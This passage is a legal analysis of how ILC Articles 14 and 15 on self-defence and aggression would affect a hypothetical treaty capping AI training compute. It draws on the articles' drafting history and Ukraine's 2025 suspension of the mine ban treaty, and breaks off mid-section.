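# Self-defence, aggression and the suspension of treaties: Articles 14 and 15 of the ILC's 2011 articles, applied to limits on AI development

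## What war does to treaties, and what the two articles say

The International Law Commission (ILC) is the United Nations body of legal experts that codifies international law and proposes its development. In 2011 it adopted 18 articles and an annex on how armed conflict affects treaties (the "2011 Articles"). Article 14 lets a state acting in self-defence suspend treaty obligations that are incompatible with its defence. Article 15 forbids an aggressor to leave or suspend a treaty if doing so would benefit it. Both articles apply to treaties in general, so they would also cover a treaty limiting the development of artificial intelligence (AI), if states ever concluded one. A state at war would have a motive to escape such a treaty, since better AI might help it win.

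### Ending a treaty, pausing it, and the law on force

States can get out of treaty obligations in several ways. Termination ends the treaty. Withdrawal ends one party's membership, and in a multilateral treaty the other parties normally stay bound to each other. Suspension temporarily releases parties from their obligations, but the treaty stays in existence and the obligations are supposed to resume.

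The general rules on suspending treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. During a suspension, its Article 72 requires parties to refrain from acts "tending to obstruct the resumption of the operation of ...", in the English text reprinted in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1987), East Germany's law gazette. For many treaties this is easy. A state that suspends a fishing quota can return to it next season, but a state that suspends a limit on AI training and then trains a powerful model still has the model when the suspension ends. It is doubtful that Article 72 would apply to a suspension caused by war, for reasons given below, and the 2011 Articles contain no equivalent duty.

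The other relevant law is the UN Charter, which forbids states to use force against one another in Article 2(4). Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack, both for the attacked state ("individual" self-defence) and for states that come to its aid ("collective" self-defence). The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and a state using it must report its actions to the Council. The General Assembly defined aggression in resolution 3314 of 1974 as the unlawful use of armed force by a state. On the usual view, there is no self-defence against lawful self-defence, so two states fighting each other cannot both be acting in lawful self-defence, though both usually claim to be.

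The Vienna Convention does not settle how war affects treaties. Under Article 73, nothing in the Convention prejudges any question about a treaty that arises "from the outbreak of hostilities between States". The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011) explains why. When the ILC was drafting the law of treaties in 1963, it concluded that studying hostilities would inevitably require it to consider the UN Charter's rules on force and whether a particular resort to war was legal. It did not think it could conveniently take that on. The diplomats at the Vienna Conference later added Article 73 to reserve the question expressly.

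The gap exists because the drafters saw that they could not say what war does to treaties without also asking who was fighting lawfully. The ILC returned to the subject in 2004. Ian Brownlie, the first Special Rapporteur on the topic (the member who prepares the drafts), proposed a full set of articles in 2005. Lucius Caflisch took over in 2009 and guided the text to adoption.

### The order of inquiry in Articles 3 to 7

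Articles 14 and 15 come near the end of the text, under the heading "Miscellaneous". In the earlier articles, the ILC sets out questions, in order of priority, that apply to every state at war, whether or not it is the defender.

The starting point is Article 3, under which an armed conflict does not by itself terminate or suspend a treaty, either between the warring states or between one of them and a state outside the war. This was not always the accepted view. In 1817 a British court called treaties "perishable things" whose obligations end when hostilities begin. American courts were more careful. The US Supreme Court held in 1823 that treaties meant to be permanent, and to deal with war as well as peace, are at most suspended while a war lasts. In 1929 it distinguished between types of treaty, saying that boundary treaties survive war and treaties of friendship and alliance generally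 do not.

Article 3 is weaker than it looks because it only rejects the presumption that treaties stop operating in wartime. The ILC considered adding a positive presumption that they continue, but decided against it, partly because it was not sure that this would reflect existing law. Under Article 3, a state can no longer treat the existence of a war as enough to end a treaty. It has to give some further reason, and the next four articles concern what that reason could be.

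Under Article 4, if the treaty has its own provisions on how it operates in armed conflict, those provisions apply. They are therefore the first thing to check, and a well-drafted clause may settle the matter. The ILC called such clauses "a practice worth encouraging" but acknowledged that treaty drafters rarely write them.

If the text gives no clear answer, Article 5 calls for the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, chiefly Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention. In 1963 the General Counsel of the US Department of Defense considered whether the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty applied in time of war and concluded that it "cannot properly be so construed". In the opinion, which the International Law Commission quotes in its work on the annex, the General Counsel argued that when states want to outlaw a weapon or an action in wartime, they normally say so expressly. A government lawyer could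 use the same argument against any arms limit that does not mention war.

If interpretation also fails to settle the question, Article 6 requires considering all relevant factors. These include the nature of the treaty (its subject matter, object and purpose, content and number of parties) and the character of the conflict (including its territorial extent, scale, intensity and duration). It is therefore much harder to argue that a treaty continues when its only two parties fight a long, intense war than when two of its hundred parties have a border clash. The ILC suggested, as a matter of policy, softening the effect on treaties with many parties outside the war. Otherwise it gave no guidance on how to weigh the factors and said that it did not find more specific guidelines practicable.

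Article 7 refers to the annex, which lists twelve kinds of treaty whose subject matter implies that they continue in wartime, in whole or in part. They include treaties on the laws of war, boundaries, human rights, the environment, international watercourses, diplomatic relations and the peaceful settlement of disputes, as well as "multilateral law-making treaties", a category whose scope is uncertain. The list does not include arms control or disarmament treaties. It is only indicative, so this omission does not prove that such treaties lapse, but a state that wants an arms limit to survive a war has to argue that the treaty belongs to another category or rely on the Article 6 factors.

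Under Article 9, a state that wants to terminate, withdraw from or suspend a treaty because of a war must notify the other parties. The notice takes effect on receipt, but the state may go ahead only if no party objects within a reasonable time. If one does, the parties must seek a settlement by negotiation, arbitration, a court or some other peaceful means, and the issue stays open until they reach one. Under Article 11, a suspension normally applies to the whole treaty. A state can confine it to particular clauses if those clauses are separable in application, if they were not an essential basis of the other parties' consent, and if continuing with the rest would not be unjust.

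### Articles 14 and 15

None of these steps depends on who started the war. The ILC considered making the legality of the force used one of the Article 6 factors, but handled it separately in Articles 14 to 16.

Under Article 14, a state exercising individual or collective self-defence in accordance with the Charter may suspend the operation of a treaty to which it is a party, in whole or in part, "insofar as that operation is incompatible with the exercise of that right". This condition is the incompatibility test, and it limits the suspension to whatever in the treaty conflicts with the state's defence. Article 14 gives no right to terminate the treaty.

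According to the ILC's commentary, the right does not override provisions designed for armed conflict, such as the Geneva Conventions, so an attacked state cannot suspend its duties to prisoners of war. More generally, the ILC made Article 14 subject to Articles 6 and 7. The right can cover treaties with third states as well as treaties with the attacker, although the ILC thought cases involving third states less likely. It does not apply to civil wars. The commentary also leaves in place the ordinary rules on notice, objection, time limits and settlement, but does not explain how a state under attack could wait for these procedures.

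Under Article 15, a state that commits aggression within the meaning of the Charter and resolution 3314 may not terminate, withdraw from or suspend a treaty because of the resulting war "if the effect would be to the benefit of that State" (the benefit test). The prohibition covers all three actions, whereas Article 14 permits only suspension. Article 15 does not prohibit an aggressor from taking these actions if it would gain nothing from them. A state counts as an aggressor only for the war in question, so the finding does not carry over to its later conflicts.

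Both articles are based on a resolution that the Institute of International Law, a private association of scholars, adopted in Helsinki in 1985. The Institute's self-defence rule let a defending state suspend incompatible treaties "subject to any consequences resulting from a later determination by the Security Council" that the same state was the aggressor. The ILC left this proviso out of Article 14 and relied instead on Article 15 and on Article 16, which preserves the effect of Security Council decisions.

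Caflisch wrote in *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* that Article 15 presupposes a determination, or authoritative finding, by the Security Council identifying the aggressor. According to the ILC's commentary, if the Council makes no determination, even the accused state may proceed under Article 4 and the articles after it, like any other state at war.

### The standing of the text

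The 2011 Articles are not a treaty, and it is disputed whether any of them bind states as customary law. The ILC recommended that the General Assembly take note of the articles now and consider a convention based on them later.

The Assembly took the first step on 9 December 2011, when it annexed the articles to a resolution and commended them to governments "without prejudice to the question of their future adoption", according to *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties*, the International Law Commission's guide to the drafting history. The Assembly never took the second step. When its Sixth (Legal) Committee debated the matter in 2014, several delegations opposed a convention, others preferred to keep the articles as guidelines, and a few were open to an eventual convention, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* summary. The Assembly commended the articles again and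 postponed the question for three years.

In its next resolution, *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties* (2017), the UN General Assembly invited states to use the articles as a reference "whenever appropriate" and promised to return to the question "at an appropriate time". The earlier resolutions had each named a year. Arnold Pronto, a UN legal officer, read the change as effectively ending the idea of a treaty in *The Work of the Sixth Committee of the United Nations General Assembly* (2020). The outcome looks less unusual in the context he gives. Since 2001 the ILC had sent the Assembly ten sets of draft articles with a recommendation for a treaty, and the Assembly had acted only on this one, by ending regular discussion of it.

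The Sixth Committee has apparently not returned to the topic. Pronto's review of the committee's work in 2018 and 2019 does not discuss it. It is missing from the UN General Assembly's *Allocation of agenda items to the Sixth Committee* (2020) and from the 2025 allocation, from the international law items in the UN General Assembly's *Agenda of the seventy-eighth session of the General Assembly* (2023), and from the Sixth Committee's lists for 2021, 2022 and 2024. The United Nations list for the autumn 2026 session, which uses provisional numbering, also omits it. States today would still consult the 2011 text.

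### A limit on AI development

In this report, an AI development limit is a treaty obligation that restricts the training or building of AI systems, together with the checks that support it. For example, two states might agree to a compute cap, under which nobody on their territory may train an AI model using more than a fixed number of calculations. Each state would also agree to declare its large data centres and let the other's inspectors visit them, because neither would trust the cap otherwise.

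No binding limit on AI development appears to be in force between states as of December 2026. The closest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, sets no limit on training, and excludes national defence. Any account of how the 2011 Articles would treat an AI limit is therefore a prediction based on a non-binding text.

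Suppose, though, that the two states have signed such a treaty, with no provision about war, and then go to war with each other. Under Article 3, the war does not automatically end or suspend the treaty. Article 4 does not apply without a provision about war, the argument from the test ban is available under Article 5, and the annex does not list arms limits. The Article 6 factors could be argued either way. That leaves Articles 14 and 15, which depend on who is defending and who is attacking. Each government announces that it is the victim of an armed attack, notifies the other that it is suspending the compute cap and the inspections under Article 14, and objects that Article 15 bars its enemy from doing the same. What happens to the treaty when both sides say they are the defender?

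## The view that the attacked state should have more freedom than its attacker

Rival claims of self-defence are the hard case. The ILC started from an easier one when it drafted Articles 14 and 15, in which one state has plainly attacked another and the two share a treaty. It thought the war should not change both states' treaty rights in the same way. Its reasons are good, but its rules give the attacked state less freedom than those reasons would justify.

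### Why equal rules would favour the attacker

An aggressor has already broken the Charter's ban on force. If its victim's treaty obligations stayed unchanged, the aggressor could demand strict performance and so deprive the victim of all or part of its right to defend itself. The International Law Commission wrote Article 14 to prevent this.

Suppose two neighbouring states have agreed to keep troops out of a strip along their border, and one invades the other across it. The victim would break the treaty if it sent troops into its own half of the strip to stop the invasion. It could, however, suspend the treaty on the ordinary ground that the invader has seriously breached it. A compute cap shows more clearly why a victim might need a separate rule. A state can invade its neighbour while staying below the cap and declaring every data centre, which leaves the victim with no breach of the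 cap to cite. The victim must still forgo any AI system above the limit that might help it fight, and it must admit the invader's inspectors to buildings that the invader may want to bomb.

An attacker also chooses when the war starts. Even if both states have the same obligations, the attacker can prepare within the treaty's limits and strike when those limits disadvantage the other side more.

Another argument concerns incentives. If war released both sides from a treaty, a state that wanted to leave and had no lawful way to do so could start a war. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 3058th meeting* (2010), Lucius Caflisch defended what became Article 15 with a French proverb to the effect that ill-gotten gains never prosper. Caflisch said both articles were meant to bring a moral dimension into the law of treaties.

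This view dates from the twentieth century. The older view was that war annuls treaties, whoever started it. Brownlie's *First report on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties* (2005) described a strand of scholarship that rejected the older view because the law on force had changed since 1919, and above all since the Charter. These scholars reasoned that since states no longer have a general right to go to war, going to war should not be a general way of dissolving treaties.

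These arguments support both the claim that the victim should be freer than before and the claim that the attacker should not be. One can accept either claim without the other, as some members of the ILC did. Both claims assume that somebody can tell which state is the attacker, an assumption the ILC refused to make in its first draft.

### From the Helsinki resolution to Brownlie's retreat

Both articles were modelled on the Institute of International Law's 1985 Helsinki resolution, *The Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*. Its Article 7 contained the self-defence rule, with the proviso about a later Security Council finding. Article 8 required a state carrying out a Council resolution on a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression to terminate or suspend any treaty that conflicted with the resolution. Article 9 forbade an aggressor to terminate or suspend a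 treaty to its own benefit. Together, these rules let the defender act at once, let the Council correct a false claim of self-defence afterwards, and keep the aggressor bound throughout.

Brownlie quoted these articles in 2005 but proposed the opposite in the first ILC draft. Under his draft Article 10, whether the warring parties acted lawfully under general international law or the Charter would not affect the termination or suspension of a treaty, though a separate clause preserved binding decisions of the Security Council.

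Brownlie gave two reasons. The first was that, without an authoritative finding, a state's assertion that its enemy had acted illegally would be "self-serving" and would damage the stability of treaty relations. The second was that he wanted, as a matter of policy, to keep the project away from the law on the use of force. The first reason is the serious one, because if an accusation were enough to release the accuser from a treaty, every state at war would make one.

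Governments raised concerns in the Sixth Committee, and critics complained that the draft seemed to ignore the illegality of some uses of force. By 2007 Brownlie was defending the narrower claim that an illegal attack, like any other, has no automatic effect on treaties, because it is not always clear at the outbreak of a war who the aggressor is (summarised in International Law Commission 2007). That claim is easier to accept than the 2005 draft, which on its face covered every termination or suspension, automatic or not.

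Brownlie nevertheless gave way and replaced the draft with the Institute's Article 7, word for word, including the clause about a later finding by the Security Council. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2929th meeting* (2007) shows his reluctance. Paula Escarameia, a member of the ILC, welcomed the new text but, like her colleague Alain Pellet, could not understand why Brownlie had resisted it. Brownlie admitted to "some intellectual resentment" at having to redraft the article and agreed to "bow to social pressure". His resentment came from a worry about the ILC's standing. He thought that a glass ceiling kept the ILC from any question that might lead to amending the Charter, and that the General Assembly had probably never expected it to come so close to the law on force.

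The new draft satisfied few of its supporters, because Brownlie had taken over the Institute's Article 7 without Article 9, its rule against aggressors. Donald McRae pointed out that, under the rest of the draft, any state at war could notify the others and try to suspend a treaty, and nothing excluded an aggressor. The article on self-defence might therefore only give the victim explicitly a right "that the aggressor State implicitly had in any case", which would leave the two sides equal. Escarameia, Maurice Kamto and Salifou Fomba also wanted the ILC to take up Article 9.

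Kamto would have gone further than the Institute, suggesting that a war of aggression might suspend treaties automatically unless the victim chose to keep them going. Only the victim could then terminate them, by notifying the aggressor. This is the fullest version of the view that the attacked state should be freer, because it leaves every decision about the treaty to the victim and does not require it to file a notice before defending itself. But a mistake about which state is the victim would do more harm, since the treaty would be suspended before anyone had decided the question.

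Edmundo Vargas Carreño suggested almost the reverse, replacing the defender's right with the Institute's prohibition on aggressors. This would stop the attacker from benefiting from the war without giving the victim any new power to set treaties aside. He was worried about treaties on weapons of mass destruction and shared a British concern that a unilateral right to suspend might make treaty relations less stable.

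### The clause that the ILC dropped

In 2008 the ILC met McRae's objection. Its first complete draft, printed in that year's report to the UN General Assembly, gave the defender a right in draft Article 13 and placed a prohibition on the aggressor in draft Article 15. The ILC also added withdrawal, which the Institute had not mentioned, to the list of things an aggressor may not do. This matters most for treaties with many parties, because a state that wants to leave one usually withdraws, and the treaty stays in force for the others.

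But the clause about a later Security Council finding had been removed. According to Caflisch's 2010 account, the Drafting Committee at first adopted the Institute's Article 7 as it stood. The full Commission objected to the closing clause and sent the article back, and the committee deleted it. Kamto had objected the year before that the clause should not refer to the Security Council alone, since the International Court of Justice and the General Assembly had also found states responsible for unlawful force or aggression.

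As Special Rapporteur, Caflisch recommended leaving the phrase out. Caflisch argued that the ILC "could not constantly change its mind", that a rule about the consequences of a wrong claim of self-defence might go beyond the law of treaties and so beyond the ILC's mandate, and that, in any event, the draft article preserving Security Council decisions already covered the subject. Caflisch still acknowledged that a state that believed or claimed it was defending itself did not always meet the conditions for self-defence, and that its suspension of a treaty might then be illegal. The suspension might also be unjustified because the treaty had never hindered the state's defence, or it might harm states outside the war.

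The deletion changed less than it first appears to, because a false defender can still lose its case under Article 15, and Article 16 preserves whatever the Council decides. But it did make the benefit test more important. Under the Institute's text, a finding of aggression could have consequences for the suspension whether or not the false defender had gained from the suspension, and Caflisch understood those consequences to include the fate of the suspended treaty and questions of responsibility. Under the 2011 Articles, a state found to be the aggressor loses its suspension only if it also benefited. If it did not benefit, its notice is judged by the ordinary criteria.

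The Institute's Article 8 imposed a duty to terminate or suspend treaties that conflict with a Council resolution. The ILC similarly replaced this duty with a clause saying that the articles do not affect the Council's decisions. Escarameia called such a clause insufficient in 2007 and wanted the ILC to tackle the question "head-on".

According to International Law Commission documents, governments commented on the first draft before the ILC adopted the revised articles on second reading on 17 May 2011. Several endorsed the principle that an aggressor should not benefit. One wanted to separate the effects of wars from their causes, which would have meant deleting the rules on self-defence and aggression. Caflisch refused. Within the ILC, Shinya Murase proposed replacing the self-defence article with a clause that left the question open, because it is often hard to tell which side is the defender.

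### What Article 14 gives the defender

Article 14 gives the right to suspend a treaty to a state that is "exercising" self-defence in accordance with the Charter. A state that sincerely but wrongly believes it is the victim does not qualify. Since the article covers collective self-defence, an ally that lawfully comes to the victim's aid may also suspend its own treaties. One attack could therefore release several parties from an AI limit, including some that were not attacked.

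Article 14 allows the attacked state only to suspend a treaty. Escarameia had said in 2007 that a state defending itself could denounce a treaty, and Kamto would have let the victim terminate, but the ILC kept to the Institute's more modest rule. Suspension fits the purpose because the need for self-defence is temporary, but it also creates a difficulty that the commentary on Article 14 does not address. Under Article 72 of the Vienna Convention, suspending a treaty ordinarily releases both sides from their obligations to each other, and Caflisch told the ILC in 2010 that Article 72 applied by analogy. If so, a defender that suspends a two-party compute cap also frees the aggressor from it. The aggressor would have done nothing that Article 15 could forbid, and both states could train whatever models they like. Only the victim could decide whether the cap operates, but it could not escape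 the cap while keeping its enemy bound by it.

The law of state responsibility comes closer to that result. Article 21 of the ILC's 2001 articles on that subject excuses conduct in self-defence that would otherwise be a breach. This excuse protects only the state that is lawfully defending itself, and the aggressor remains bound by the treaty. Murase mentioned the provision in the 2010 debate. A defender that wanted to keep its enemy bound might do better to rely on Article 21 than to suspend the treaty.

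Article 14 allows suspension "in whole or in part", but its final wording is narrower than earlier versions. The Institute's resolution and the 2008 draft both referred to suspending "a treaty incompatible with" self-defence, which could suggest that one obstructive clause justified suspending the whole treaty. The final text allows suspension only "insofar as" the treaty's operation is incompatible. A defender that cannot safely host enemy inspectors would therefore have to show separately that the compute cap itself hinders its defence before suspending the cap as well. Article 11, the general rule on separable clauses, supports suspending the two together, since inspections would almost certainly have been an essential basis of the other party's consent to the cap. Article 14 probably prevails, because it deals with the more specific situation and the International Law Commission described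 Article 11 as moderating the effects of Articles 4 to 7.

The right to suspend also covers treaties with states outside the war, but the moral argument for it is much weaker there. A neutral state has attacked nobody, so it is not exploiting its own wrong when it asks the defender to keep a promise. The only argument left for releasing the defender is necessity, since a treaty can obstruct a state's defence whoever the other party is. This would matter a great deal for a treaty limiting AI development if it had fifty parties and only two were at war.

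Article 14 excludes civil wars because it refers to self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter. A government fighting rebels could not use it to suspend a compute cap, even if the rebels had foreign weapons and money. It would have to argue from the general factors in Article 6, which include outside involvement.

The most important limit came from governments' comments. One government argued that a state in self-defence could not conceivably have a broader power to suspend treaties than states at war in general. It wanted the right to be subject to the rule on treaties whose subject matter implies that they continue in wartime. Caflisch did not think the point indispensable, but the ILC accepted it in the commentary, which makes Article 14 subject to Articles 6 and 7. A state acting in self-defence therefore may not suspend a treaty if the suspension would be barred in armed conflict generally.

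Taken literally, this concession leaves Article 14 with no effect. If no state at war may suspend a particular treaty, the defender may not suspend it either, and if any state at war may suspend it, the defender does not need Article 14. McRae's objection would then apply again in another form. The two sides would be unequal only because Article 15 takes a right away from the aggressor.

On a milder reading, Article 14 could let the defender, and no other state, suspend a treaty when the Article 6 factors point in both directions, as they do for a compute cap. The commentary's example of what the defender must keep is the Geneva Conventions, which are very different from an arms limit. The milder reading is more sensible because it gives Article 14 a purpose, but a hostile government could quote the commentary against it.

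The ordinary rules on notice and objection, which Article 14 leaves in place, weaken the right further. In the 2007 debate, McRae thought it highly unlikely that states at war would give notice, let alone wait the three months that the Vienna Convention can require, and Escarameia asked for a faster procedure for the victim. The ILC replaced the three months with a "reasonable time" but did not give the victim a faster procedure. If the ordinary procedure applies in full, the aggressor can hold the victim to the treaty, at least formally, by objecting to its notice, and Article 15 does not prevent such an objection. This is very close to the abuse that Article 14 was supposed to prevent, and a treaty that gave the victim's notice immediate effect would fit the ILC's reasoning better.

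It is also unclear how the suspension ends. The Institute's resolution said that suspended treaties should resume as soon as possible after the war. Article 13 of the 2011 Articles refers instead to the Article 6 factors, and according to its commentary the rule on resumption applies only to treaties suspended under Article 6, so a suspension under Article 14 seems to fall outside it. The wording of Article 14 suggests an end point, since no treaty is incompatible with self-defence once the defence is over, but a state that expects another attack will say that its defence is not over.

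### What Article 15 takes from the aggressor

Article 15 applies only to aggression. Caflisch considered extending it to every use of force that violates Article 2(4) of the Charter and offered the ILC wording for this, but preferred the narrower rule. A state that uses force unlawfully without committing aggression therefore has the same right to suspend treaties as any other state at war.

Some governments wanted to remove the reference to the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression. They feared that it would stop the law from developing, or encourage states to decide for themselves that other states had committed aggression. Caflisch found neither argument persuasive, and the reference stayed.

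Another objection concerned long wars. It held that after several years, a state's gain from suspending a treaty may have causes other than its original attack, so the gain is not a profit from aggression. The objection has some merit. A state that started a small border war might want to drop a compute cap four years later because a third country had made a breakthrough. Caflisch acknowledged that the point was subtle but rejected it because accepting it would, in his view, amount to approving the aggressor's actions. The final text requires that the war result from the aggression, but it does not require proof that the aggression caused the benefit.

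If the prohibition applies, the aggressor's notice has no effect and the treaty continues to bind the aggressor, unless the treaty has particular rules on the matter.

The prohibition applies only when a state leaves or suspends a treaty as a consequence of the war. Article 18 preserves other grounds in the law of treaties, including a material breach by the other side and a fundamental change of circumstances. The Vienna Convention limits an aggressor's use of the second ground, since a state cannot rely on a change it caused by violating its obligations to the other parties. An ordinary withdrawal clause leaves a bigger gap. Suppose a compute cap allows any party to leave on six months' notice for reasons of national security. An aggressor could use the clause and say it is leaving under the treaty, not because of the war, and the wording of Article 15 does not clearly prevent this.

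### What counts as a benefit

An aggressor may still suspend a treaty if it gains nothing by doing so. This exception is easier to justify for treaties that the war has made pointless. If fighting has closed the airspace between two countries, suspending their agreement on passenger flights may help neither of them, and there is no reason to keep it formally in operation just to punish the aggressor.

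However, neither the Institute nor the ILC defined "benefit" or set a minimum for it. Nearly every obligation costs money to perform, even if only an official's salary, so a state released from one nearly always saves something. If any saving counts as a benefit, Article 15's ban has almost no exceptions. Counting only substantial or military gains would require someone to decide how much is enough.

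The source of the benefit is also unclear. Article 15 asks whether terminating, withdrawing from or suspending the treaty would benefit the aggressor. Most of the International Law Commission's commentary follows this wording, but one sentence asks instead whether the state benefits "from the aggression", and Caflisch repeated the phrase in a later introduction to the articles. The difference could decide a case. Suppose an aggressor is losing the war, has gained nothing from its attack, and suspends the compute cap in the hope that a better AI system will rescue it. Because it has not benefited from the aggression, the commentary's phrase would leave it free to suspend when its motive is strongest. The article's own wording would almost certainly prevent this, because the aggressor would benefit from the suspension. A tribunal should prefer that wording, which the commentary returns to at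 the end of the same paragraph, but the aggressor's lawyers could still cite the other phrase.

The date of the assessment also matters. The article refers to what the effect "would be", while the commentary refers partly to whether a confirmed aggressor "has benefited" from setting its obligations aside. These tests could give different results for a compute cap, since training a large model takes time and may fail. If the benefit is judged afterwards, an aggressor whose training run collapsed would have suspended the cap validly, while one whose run succeeded would not. Neither state could have known its obligations when it started. Judging the likely effect at the time of suspension avoids this problem, and it treats the freedom to train as a benefit even before any model exists.

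The commentary states that the Security Council, a judge or an arbitrator may assess the benefit, but that it is for the Council to determine whether aggression occurred.

The hardest issue is what to compare the suspension with. Suppose an aggressor suspends a compute cap and then argues, in terms AI safety researchers might recognise, that an unrestricted race is dangerous for everyone. Its enemy will respond by building larger systems too, it says, and both countries will end up poorer and less safe than they were under the cap. It concludes that Article 15 does not prohibit the suspension, because the suspension benefits nobody.

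A simple model shows where the argument is strong and where it fails. The numbers below are invented, and higher numbers mean better outcomes for the aggressor.

| | Defender keeps the cap | Defender drops the cap |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggressor keeps the cap** | 3 | 0 |
| **Aggressor drops the cap** | 4 | 1 |

The aggressor is comparing both states keeping the cap, worth 3 to it, with both dropping it, worth 1. On that comparison it loses 2 by suspending. But if the defender's conduct is held fixed, the aggressor gains 1 either way. It moves from 3 to 4 if the defender keeps to the cap, and from 0 to 1 if the defender has dropped it.

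The aggressor's best reply is that its enemy's response is part of "the effect" of the suspension, and that it would be artificial to ignore a response everyone could foresee. This is reasonable as a matter of ordinary causation, but it works only if the defender was still complying when the aggressor suspended and was certain to follow quickly. A delay of a few months gives the aggressor a head start, which in a war may be all it wanted. If the defender had already lawfully stopped complying because the cap hindered its defence, mutual restraint was no longer available, and the aggressor cannot use it as the baseline. The model also leaves out relative strength. A state with five times as many AI chips as its enemy may gain a military advantage from a race that makes both countries worse off.

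The purpose of Article 15 also counts against the aggressor. On the aggressor's reading, the more destructive a race would be, the freer it would be to start one, so the prohibition would fail for the treaties whose collapse does the most harm. A tribunal applying the principle that nobody should profit from an unlawful war would probably assume that the defender's conduct stayed the same and find that the aggressor benefits. No court or arbitrator appears to have decided the point, and the text does not rule out the aggressor's reading.

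An aggressor's own written justification may be the best evidence against it. Almost any aggressor that suspends a compute cap will claim self-defence under Article 14. It will then have to explain how the cap prevents it from defending itself, and so how larger AI systems would help it to fight. If the Security Council later finds that it was the aggressor, it will already have described the benefit that bars suspension under Article 15.

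## The view that some limits must bind the attacked state too

Article 14 allows a state to suspend treaty obligations that hinder its self-defence. But states accept some obligations because they expect a country at war to want to break them. A ban on chemical weapons hinders any army that wants to use gas, including one defending its own territory, and the states that agreed to the ban knew this. On the view discussed here, such a limit must bind the attacked state as firmly as the attacker.

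A rule against using a weapon matters mostly in war. If being attacked released a state from the rule, the rule would lapse for at least one side as soon as it was needed. It would probably lapse for both, because attackers usually claim to be defending themselves too.

The rule also protects people who had no say in starting the war. International lawyers separate whether a state may fight from how it may fight, so even a state with a perfect claim to self-defence may not shoot prisoners. The ILC accepted this for the Geneva Conventions, and the dispute is over which other treaties should be treated the same way.

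The obvious objection is that an attacked state may lose the war if it keeps to the limits. Ukraine acted against this view in July 2025, when it suspended a treaty ban on anti-personnel mines during Russia's invasion.

### The mine ban and its wartime clause

Under Article 1 of the 1997 Ottawa Convention, or Mine Ban Treaty, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. The campaign group Human Rights Watch, in a legal paper on the Ukrainian case, traced this wording to the Chemical Weapons Convention and argued that it covers war as well as peace. The treaty also forbids reservations, so no state could join while exempting itself from the ban in wartime. It had 162 parties in December 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), but the United States, China and Russia never joined.

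Article 20 lets a party withdraw on six months' notice if it explains its reasons. But under paragraph 3, if the state is at war when the six months run out, the withdrawal does not take effect "before the end of the armed conflict". The treaty has no clause on suspension.

Five of Russia's neighbours gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention under its ordinary withdrawal clause. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did so on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to the Convention's *Final report* (2025) on the parties' annual meeting. They argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed their security situation. None of them was at war, so Article 20(3) did not delay their withdrawals, and the last, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start producing mines, according to the Arms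 Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. By October 2026 Finland intended to buy a million mines for €100 million, according to Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026). Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty.

### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was already at war. Its best advocates in print are Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, two officers in its defence ministry's legal department. They give the background in *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point. Ukraine ratified the treaty in 2005. It reduced its stockpile from about 5.6 million mines in 2015 to 3.4 million in 2020, while Russia and Russian-backed forces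 were laying mines on its territory. In 2016 and 2018 it asked for a solution for members attacked by non-members, and according to the two officers nobody responded. After the full-scale invasion of 2022, Russian forces used at least thirteen types of anti-personnel mine.

On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed a decree on leaving the Ottawa Convention. The foreign ministry's explanation appears in Petrenko (2025), *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*. The ministry said that Russia's mass use of mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor" and that nobody could have foreseen this when Ukraine joined. It said this put Ukraine in an unequal situation "that restricts its right to self-defence" under Article 51 of the UN Charter. It called the decision "necessary and proportionate", which are the usual conditions for lawful self-defence.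 This is very close to an Article 14 argument, although the ministry did not mention the 2011 Articles.

The government then chose a different legal route. On 15 July, Parliament passed a law suspending the treaty. Of the 334 members present, 299 voted in favour, and the law took effect two days later. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) quotes the law as "guided by the provisions of Article 62" of the Vienna Convention. Article 62 lets a state leave or suspend a treaty if an unforeseen change has removed an essential basis of the parties' consent and radically transformed the obligations still to be performed.

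Zavorotko and Plotnikov report that, in an explanatory note to the bill, the government relied on two changes besides Russia's use of mines. One was the failure of the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promised not to use force against Ukraine. The other was an alleged intention of Russia's leaders to exterminate Ukrainians as a nation. The government also wrote that Ukraine preferred suspension to withdrawal because it shared the treaty's aims and intended to comply again later. Until the threat had passed, suspension would allow "unlimited use of necessary types of weapons".

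Ukraine's formal notification, reproduced in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), is a single sentence. It announces a suspension "in accordance with the provisions of the Vienna Convention" but does not name an article or mention self-defence. Ukraine sent it on 18 July and dated the suspension from 17 July.

Ukraine had therefore made a public case about self-defence and a legal case about changed circumstances. A state pleading self-defence has to show that the treaty obstructs its defence now, whereas one pleading changed circumstances has to show what the parties took for granted when they agreed to the treaty, in Ukraine's case twenty years earlier.

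### Had circumstances fundamentally changed?

Duncan Hollis, a law professor at Temple University, thought the argument would fail. In *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), which the Lieber Institute published shortly before parliament voted, he pointed out that the negotiators had clearly foreseen that war might tempt a state to leave, and had written Article 20(3) to prevent this. Article 20 also applies whether or not the enemy is a party to the convention.

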